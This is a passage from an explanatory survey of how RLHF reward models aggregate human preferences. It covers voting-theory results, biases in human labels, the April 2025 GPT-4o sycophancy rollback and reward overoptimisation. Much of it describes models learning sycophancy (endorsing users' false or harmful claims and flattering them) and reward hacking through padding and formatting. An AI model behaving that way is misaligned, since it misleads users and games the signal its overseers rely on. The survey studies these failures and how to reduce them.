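| B over C | 100% | 82% |

If all three answers start out equally likely, training at β = 1 gives B a probability of 58% and A 29%. At β = 3, B's probability rises to 89%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this ordering follows from a general rule. When the reward model's input omits something that affects people's choices, such as who is choosing, the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equal coverage of all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

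Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short version of the argument in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the best fit, a tiny change to one answer's score leaves the loss unchanged, which happens only if the answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. For B, the predictions are 67% against A and 82% against C. Both are wrong, but they average 74.5%, which matches B's actual average. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted win rate, so the scores and the average win rates must put the answers in the same order.

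B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last and 49% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones, though its critics complain that this rewards blandness. Many developers, however, first reduce the labels on each pair to a majority vote, which they regard as removing noise. Fitting those majority labels leads to a different rule, Copeland, which ranks answers by how many others they beat and puts A first instead of B.

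The result also depends on how often C appears in the data, even though C loses to both A and B. Without C, A beats B by 51 to 49. If the developer draws both answers in each comparison independently from a pool, B overtakes A once C makes up more than 2% of the pool. Language models often produce many near-copies of one answer, as Halpern and colleagues point out, so an answer's share of the pool can be partly due to chance.

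Labellers who understood the rule could exploit it. If the 51% pretended to rank the answers A, C, B, the win rates would become 0.51 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.50 for C, and their favourite, A, would win. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes Kleine Buening and colleagues' partial defence, which takes a median of several fitted rewards.

No voting rule avoids all of these problems. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that with three or more options, only a dictatorship can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking that respects unanimous preferences and orders each pair without regard to the other options. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applied this theorem to RLHF.

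### The missing strength of preference

Suppose the developer wants the answer that people value most on average. The rankings in the example do not determine which answer that is. The next table shows two cases that produce the same labels but have different best answers. Each person values the answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Case | 51% group: A, B, C | 49% group: A, B, C | Average for A | Average for B |
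|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority finds B nearly as good as A | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Majority finds B nearly worthless | 1, 0.02, 0 | 0.98, 1, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options by their average value across people using comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Low-income users may then lose their chance of affording college, while the majority gains only a little convenience.

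The fitted order matches the average order if people's deviations from the average value are independent across answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each answer. Information about the grant violates this condition because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about most other advice.

### Three groups and a flat reward

Suppose three equal groups rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The first and third groups prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Each of these preferences has a two-thirds majority, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though every person's ranking is consistent. Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

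Each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons against one rival and one third against the other, so all three have a win rate of one half and the best-fitting scores are equal. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows why no scores could fit these preferences exactly. A two-thirds preference requires a score gap of log 2, so the three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 3 log 2, but score differences around any cycle must add up to zero.

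Equal scores leave the policy unchanged, whatever the value of β. If the reference policy gave answer A 90% of the time, the trained policy does too. Everybody here has a definite favourite, but a population with no preference among the answers would produce the same equal scores.

Uneven sampling can hide the cycle. If the dataset contains no comparisons of C with A, scores of log 2, 0 and −log 2 for A, B and C fit the remaining labels perfectly. These scores predict that 80% of people prefer A to C, when 67% prefer C to A. Leaving out the comparisons of A with B would put B first, and leaving out those of B with C would put C first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same paradox to argue that the result of RLHF depends on which comparisons the developer collected.

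A more detailed reward model doesn't solve the problem. Dong and colleagues split the model's error into a part caused by treating different answers as alike and a part caused by preferences that no single score can fit. Finer distinctions between answers reduce the first part but can increase the second by exposing more cycles. In their experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Later sections cover policies designed for cyclic preferences and the oscillation that cycles can cause in repeated training.

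### When a reward overrules everyone

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, judged reward learning by two requirements (axioms) from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets a higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the learned reward to rank answers as majorities do, provided that the majority preferences form a ranking and some available reward function can produce it. The fitted scores in the 51–49 example violate this second axiom, because majorities rank the answers A, B, C and the scores rank them B, A, C.

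A reward model preserves unanimous preferences if it can score each answer independently, but in practice it computes scores from features that answers share. Ge and colleagues studied linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features, and proved that these can violate both axioms. The result holds for Bradley–Terry and many other convex losses, even if every person supplies a complete ranking.

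Their construction starts with three answers. D has feature values (2, 1), E has (1, 1) and F has (0, 0). 60% of people like both features equally, so they rank the answers D, E, F. The other 40% only want less of the first feature, so they rank them F, E, D. Every pair splits 60 to 40, so evenly spaced scores fit best. The first feature alone gives even spacing, so the best linear reward ignores the second. The construction then adds a near-copy of each answer, and the copy of F has values (−0.01, 0.02). The first group slightly prefers this copy to F because its features add up to 0.01, and the second group prefers it because it has less of the first feature. Everyone prefers the copy, but the reward ranks it below F because it still depends almost entirely on the first feature.

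Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to spending a limited budget. Disagreement limits how large the scores can grow, and comparisons that are common or between very different answers have the most influence on how the fit uses that range. They also proved that more flexible rewards do not remove the problem. For polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks of any fixed width with suitably bounded parameters, there is a set of answers and voters for which the reward overrules a unanimous preference.

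They treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. Unanimity is more plausible among a few principles than among thousands of people, and a reward that went against it would score an answer higher even though it was both less helpful and more toxic. By changing the data, they could guarantee that linear rewards respect unanimous preferences (Pareto optimality), but under idealised conditions in which the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and the two answers in a pair are always the same distance apart. Majority consistency could still fail under these conditions.

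Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top down, considering only the answers that a linear reward could put in each place and picking the one that beats the most others. It never overrides a unanimous preference. The researchers present their results as a theoretical framework and don't claim that the method outperforms RLHF. Their proofs don't show how often real reward models break the axioms.

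### How much average welfare can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how much average utility can be lost when a policy is trained only on comparisons. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that the policy may achieve only half the average utility it could have.

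Their model gives every person a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and assumes that each person's choices follow a separate Bradley–Terry model. Let s be the sharpness of those choices, so that someone prefers answer x to answer y with probability σ(s × (utility of x − utility of y)). If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

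when there are many possible answers, even with unlimited data. Without a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this number.

| Sharpness s | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower limit for any method | Upper limit for RLHF, no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

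The worst case gets worse as people choose more reliably. Someone who barely prefers one answer will often choose the other, so random variation in a person's choices carries information about how strong their preferences are. That information disappears as choices become certain.

The proof of the lower limit uses a population in which every comparison splits evenly. At s = 5, for example, this happens when about 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others has 0.08, but the labels give no way to tell the special answer from the others.

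A KL limit can make RLHF much worse, with distortion that grows exponentially in s. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, where most comparisons involve a popular answer that the reference policy almost never gives. The fitted reward is accurate for that answer but poor for the rare comparison between the other two. The KL limit keeps the policy from switching to the popular answer, so the result depends on how the reward ranks the other two. Nash learning, which optimises win rates directly (explained in a later section), achieves the lower limit on distortion with or without a KL limit. These are worst-case results, and a real population may lose far less.

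### Perfect labels from a single person

Strength of preference matters even when everyone agrees. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats the questions users ask as the voters. It describes a pretrained model as a set of circuits, or ways of answering, and post-training as learning which circuit to use for which question. The model cannot distinguish every question from the others, so it must often use the same circuit for many of them.

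In a version of their example, a model must choose one approach for three questions that it cannot tell apart.

| Approach | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The careful approach has the highest total, but it comes second on every question. The Borda count ranks the direct approach first because it wins two questions, and the labels don't record that it wins them narrowly and loses the third badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that preference training discourages models from double-checking their reasoning for this reason. In a test on 50 problems, an AI judge usually preferred correct answers without backtracking to equally correct answers that backtracked.

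Their general theorem assumes that the training algorithm can get unlimited, error-free comparisons of any answers it requests. Even so, for every pretrained model and every algorithm, there is some goal for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by a factor of at least order √m, where m is the number of circuits. This requires that the number of possible questions far exceed both m and the number of internal states the model can distinguish. The bound holds even if the circuits' utilities add up to 1 on each question. If people choose noisily, picking each answer with probability proportional to its utility, the possible shortfall grows to order m. The theorem does not show that ordinary goals are this difficult, and a small number of numerical ratings, of order log² m, is enough for a known voting rule to keep the loss below a constant factor.

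### How common are preference cycles?

The three-group example matters less if cycles are rare. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examined data that included rankings of cities and results from sports such as Formula 1. In 86% of these elections, one option beat every other by a majority. Another 8% had an option that tied at least one rival and lost to none. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to another, so there must be a cycle. That share was 35% for city rankings.

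*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if each person's ranking is drawn at random, with all rankings equally likely, the chance of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. That assumption fails when people agree that most bad answers are bad, and a cycle among bad answers does little harm.

Even a single AI judge can produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 on long answers to questions. One possible explanation, from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), is that a model's choices come from several consistent orderings that are active at different times, so one judge can behave like a divided population. The pipeline behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, treats cycles as inconsistencies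 and corrects the labels or gives them less weight. That makes sense if the judge is careless, but in the three-group example it would erase or weaken a preference that two thirds of people hold.

Most of the problem would remain even if there were no cycles. Neither the 51–49 example nor the college-admissions example contains one.

### Asking people how much they care

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The researchers collected more than 25,000 judgements, and labellers reported that each took about 6–10% longer than a binary choice. With these amounts, training can favour correcting one medical error over making two small improvements in style. Binary labels would count all three changes equally and so favour the two in style. Models trained on the amounts predicted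 held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than models trained on binary choices.

This addresses the trade-off between questions that Zhao and colleagues describe, at least for one person or one developer, but it does not settle how to compare people. Whitfill and Slocum explicitly aim to satisfy the developer's preference, and they divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation, which treats everyone as caring equally strongly overall. Without this correction, wealthier people would tend to count for more. For example, a student who needs a Pell Grant might offer very little money for information about it. The payments were also hypothetical, so labellers could exaggerate without paying more.

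### Several rewards instead of one

A reward model can also represent disagreement explicitly, by outputting a distribution of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models and tested them on Anthropic's public dataset, in which some labels record which answer is more helpful and others which is less harmful. For one type of model, the answer explained 89% of the variation in scores when all labels concerned helpfulness, 77% when all concerned harmlessness, and 53% when the two sets were mixed. The drop revealed a conflict between the criteria, even though the training data did not identify which criterion applied to each label.

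Developers can also use the distributions to penalise controversial answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A distributional model that scored each answer near the bottom of its range did so on 13.4%, but it was slightly less accurate on helpfulness comparisons (66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model). This caution is useful for safety, but it would also penalise an answer that a minority badly needs and the majority dislikes.

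Anonymous comparisons limit what reward models can learn when people disagree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that identifying the different types of people behind the labels requires rankings of at least three answers, so pairwise labels are not enough. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without information about the annotators, it is impossible in general to learn even which of two answers has the higher average reward. A distributional model avoids this problem only by assuming that the disagreement has a particular shape.

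*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) aims more modestly for a collection of rewards that disagree as often as people do. If 30% of people prefer one answer to another, about 30% of the rewards should score it higher. In the 51–49 example, two rewards with those weights reproduce every label, and in the three-group example three equally weighted rewards do. Halving the error the developer will tolerate roughly doubles the number of rewards needed. The method doesn't require a record of who gave which label. But each reward produces its own policy, so the developer still has to decide which policy answers a given user.

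A system that knows something about the user can choose accordingly. Suppose half of all users value only answer A and half value only answer B. Any policy that treats everyone alike provides half the possible benefit, while giving each type its favourite provides all of it. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) designed a method that tailors choices to groups, which are specified in advance and may overlap. It uses one comparison per person and achieves Gölz and colleagues' lower limit on distortion within every group at once. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under this method, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning applied to everyone together.

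If group membership does not help predict preferences, there is no gain and the original limit applies. Personal rewards also suit coffee better than many other choices, because a person's choice of coffee affects only that person. When a user asks for help with a fraud, the answer also affects the victim, but a reward fitted to the user's preferences does not account for the victim's interests.

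## Predictable biases in human judgement

Evaluators who disagree about values can still share a bias towards polished or flattering answers, and collecting more labels does not remove a shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions may also bias all evaluators in the same direction, so measuring their agreement would not reveal the problem.

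Most of the research is on confident tone, length, formatting and agreement with the user. Each of these can make an answer better, since a longer answer may be more complete and an answer should agree with a user who is right. To demonstrate a bias, a researcher has to show that people reward the feature even when it adds nothing or comes with worse content.

### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran one of the first such tests in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, a second rated overall quality, and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. The researchers also checked a subset of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

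The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. This mismatch is better evidence of bias than the correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and rated quality, because good answers may sound more confident. However, the researchers knew what they were testing, so their checks were not fully independent.

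Factual errors also lowered the quality ratings much less than refusals to answer did. Finding a factual error takes more effort than noticing a refusal.

### Length and formatting

Recent evidence on style comes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes by adding style to the Bradley–Terry model:

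P(A wins) = σ(score of model A − score of model B + γ × difference in style)

Each model has its own score, so γ does not grow merely because better models use more bold text. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answer.

| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting controlled | With length and language also controlled |
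|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

These effects are small for any one vote. An 11% rise in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. Length added 8.3% to the odds, and a more varied vocabulary added 16.8%. The estimated effect of lists shrinks almost to zero in the last column because answers with lists also tend to be longer and contain more bold text.

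Length-controlled scores, such as those on the AlpacaEval benchmark, come from the same kind of regression. After estimating γ, one sets the difference in length to zero and calculates how often the model would still win. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, its answers are one standard deviation longer than its rival's, and the extra length adds 0.2 to its log-odds of winning. Removing this advantage lowers the log-odds from 0.41 to 0.21, which is a win rate of 55%.

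The adjustment can also remove credit for real quality, because some answers are longer for good reason. When Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for all the measured features, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places in the ranking. The new ranking did not clearly match outside tests of capability any better than the old one, so they recommend publishing both.

Studies also disagree about which feature matters most. *RSI Arena* (2026) used a much smaller set of 795 votes and found the largest coefficient for lists (0.29), followed by bold text (0.22) and length (0.17). Controlling for style narrowed the gap between the best and worst of ten models from 365 rating points to 208. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of large preference models, found that length mattered more than formatting. Since these features usually occur together, their combined effect is easier to establish than their separate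 effects.

Matched pairs avoid much of this difficulty. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to add padding, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The model then rewrote each altered answer back into a plain one, so that both versions in each pair were the model's rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

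On average, people slightly disliked the added features, with a correlation of −0.12 between a feature and their choices, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model. Lists were an exception, since people liked them too. Across the reward models and AI judges, the preferred answer differed from the human majority's choice in 39.4% of cases. The AI judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

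These results suggest that people's apparent preference for long answers is partly a preference for features that usually accompany length. In the reward models' training data, when only one answer had list formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. If they chose it because its content was better organised, the error arises in the reward model, and more careful evaluators would not fix it.

### Agreement with the user

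Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, carried out the first detailed study of its origins in preference labels. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected which answer people preferred, holding the other features constant.

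No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test whether corrections are preferred to persuasive answers that endorse the misconception. Crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the bias, because a correction without an explanation is also less helpful. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model scored the endorsement higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

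*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement by first classifying the user's claim. An AI grader, which matched human judgements on about 92% of test cases, then scored how far each answer endorsed the claim. The next table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

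| Type of claim | Anthropic's dataset | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall preference for agreement is harmless, because it appears when the user is right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers to their own questions. Its voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was wrong. In such cases, evaluators in Community Alignment, which samples from five countries to capture diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

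Users have the most reason to welcome agreement when they ask for advice about personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Across three experiments, 2,405 participants rated answers that took the user's side 9–15% higher in quality than answers that didn't. In one of these, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

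The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the difference in ratings may reflect dislike of being criticised. Some participants in the live chats may also have been right about their conflict. But in the other two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom a large online community had already judged to be in the wrong, and the more flattering answer still got the higher rating.

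### How training amplifies a small bias

RLHF can amplify a small bias in evaluators' judgements. In its exact solution, the new policy is proportional to reference policy × exp(β × reward). Suppose a user states a false belief, and answers that agree get a reward 0.5 higher than answers that correct it, which corresponds to evaluators choosing agreement 62% of the time. With β = 4, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4. A model that agreed with 20% of such claims (odds of 1 to 4) will then agree with 65% of them.

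| β | Odds multiplied by | Agreement after training, from 1% | From 20% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 29% | 62% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 40% | 73% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 65% | 88% |
| 8 | 54.6 | 36% | 93% | 98% |

At β = 1, a model that starts evenly divided ends up matching the evaluators' 62%, and a larger β pushes it well above that. Even the six-point effect that Sharma and colleagues measured, equivalent to a reward gap of about 0.24, would multiply the odds by 2.6 at β = 4. The weak preferences in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data are therefore compatible with strong sycophancy after training, though their study audited the labels and did not train a model on them.

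In practice, agreeing answers don't all get the same reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that training increases agreement on a prompt exactly when the average of exp(β × reward) is higher among the reference policy's agreeing answers than among its correcting ones. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by the ratio of the first average to the second. For very small β, it is enough to compare the average rewards.

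They also trace the gap in average reward back to the labels. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, agreeing answers have the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of preferring agreement is positive, taken over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer. This average can be negative even when agreeing answers win more often. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat any correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is clumsy and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds is −0.09, so very gentle training makes the model agree slightly less. Stronger training, at β = 4, raises the odds of agreement by a factor of about 4.6, because answers are weighted by the exponential of their reward and the clumsy ones count for almost nothing.

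Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion to each, and scored 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-reward answer from a larger set of candidates increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

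Whether preference training increases or reduces sycophancy can depend on the mix of prompts and the kind of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that, during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to the user's opinion and repeated the user's mistakes. But when they used the same reward model to choose the best of several answers from another model, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat such mistakes. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference labels cannot be its only source.

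The same mechanism applies to style. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that a model trained against an English-language reward model wrote much longer answers than were typical in the reward model's training data, with many more headers, lists and bold phrases. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that optimisation favours such features because a model can add them more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

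### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback, which produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". On 2 May, it added in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

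The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 below a candid one. At β = 4, training cuts the odds of flattery to 45% of their starting value. If user ratings add 0.4 to the flattering answer's score, it leads by 0.2, and training more than doubles the odds instead. The user ratings may still be useful for most other answers.

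The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations before release, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. No deployment test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

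The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user comparisons look good.

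The episode is strong evidence that user approval can miss a serious fault, because the update came out ahead in a comparison that measured users' approval. It is weaker evidence about what caused the fault, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

Memory, another suspected cause of sycophancy, can increase it without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on questions with and without a short user profile placed just before them. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

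### Removing a bias

The most direct correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward. In the example with a gap of 0.5, subtracting 0.5 from the reward for every answer that agrees with a false claim would return agreement to its original rate. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a penalty, set separately for each prompt, prevents any increase in agreement while changing the trained policy as little as possible. They did not test it in training. The penalty requires a detector that can recognise both the false belief and the agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

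Length is easy to measure, so a developer can lower an answer's score by a fixed amount for each extra word. But this also penalises the extra words that a difficult question needs. A bias-aware reward model is meant to avoid this by estimating how much evaluators reward length, as the Compar:IA regression does, and removing that effect from the score used for training. This works only if the labels include enough pairs in which the longer answer is not the better one.

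Written criteria can reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues made Claude 2's reward model select less sycophantic answers by placing an explicit request for truthfulness before the conversation it was scoring. But criteria can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write scoring criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

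They then trained a small Llama model against an AI judge that used these criteria. For 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to cause trouble, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria emphasised the value, 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite, and 37.9% when they were neutral. The gap between emphasising a value and emphasising its opposite grew from 0.3 points after ten training steps to three points after 1,000. For 20 randomly chosen values, emphasising the value sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it, so asking for a desirable quality does not always encourage such agreement.

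Another approach is to add training pairs that counter a particular bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues took rejected answers, rewrote them to include padding, jargon or another unwanted feature, and trained reward models to keep preferring the original chosen answer. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, with almost no change in scores on a general benchmark for reward models. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

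The researchers attribute both increases to overcorrection. The reward models had already chosen lists about as often as people did, and flattering answers less often, so the new pairs pushed them further from human choices. For lists, the models are probably now rejecting a format that readers find useful. For flattery, the higher disagreement could be an improvement, because a reward model that is less biased towards flattery than people are will disagree with them more often. Human labels cannot show whether it is an improvement when the labels may be biased.

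## What happens when a model is optimised against an imperfect evaluator

No correction removes every error from a reward model, so developers train policies on scores that are partly wrong. The harm depends on how strongly training optimises the policy for the score. Some harm occurs even when the errors are random and favour no particular style of answer.

### Choosing the best of many noisy scores

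In best-of-n sampling, the simplest way to optimise against a reward model, a policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the winner's lead in score then comes from quality and half from error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show more generally that the share due to quality is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error. If the error has twice the standard deviation of quality, only a fifth of the lead comes from quality.

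The KL divergence of this selection depends only on n. If an answer outscores a fraction u of the reference policy's answers, keeping the best of n multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the chosen answers gives

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

For the best of 64 answers, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The next table applies the formula to the example with equal spreads and gives gains in standard deviations of true quality.

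| Answers n | KL (nats) | √KL | Gain in training reward | Gain in true quality | Gain if the reward had no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

True quality rises almost in proportion to √KL, so √KL is a convenient scale for the amount of optimisation. With independent normal error, the reward overstates the improvement, but choosing from more answers still gives a better answer on average.

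### True reward rises and then falls

Measuring how much harm comes from optimising against an imperfect reward model would take a great many human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as better, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised policies from the GPT-3 family against the smaller models, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

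Two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

Here R is the average gain in gold reward over the initial policy, in standard deviations, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The constants a and b (α and β in the paper) depend on the method and the reward model. The gain rises faster at first when a is larger and fades sooner when b is larger. The second formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

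The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a / (2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, which are invented values, the peak is at a KL of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still held up to n = 60,000.

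Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak gold reward. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started with a higher gold reward, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The experiment left out every problem covered in the earlier sections, because its labels had no random errors and came from a single consistent source that was right by definition. The fall in gold reward therefore came entirely from the gap between the smaller reward model and the labels it had learned from. Gao and colleagues name the mismatch between labels and what people intend as a further source of overoptimisation that their design cannot capture.

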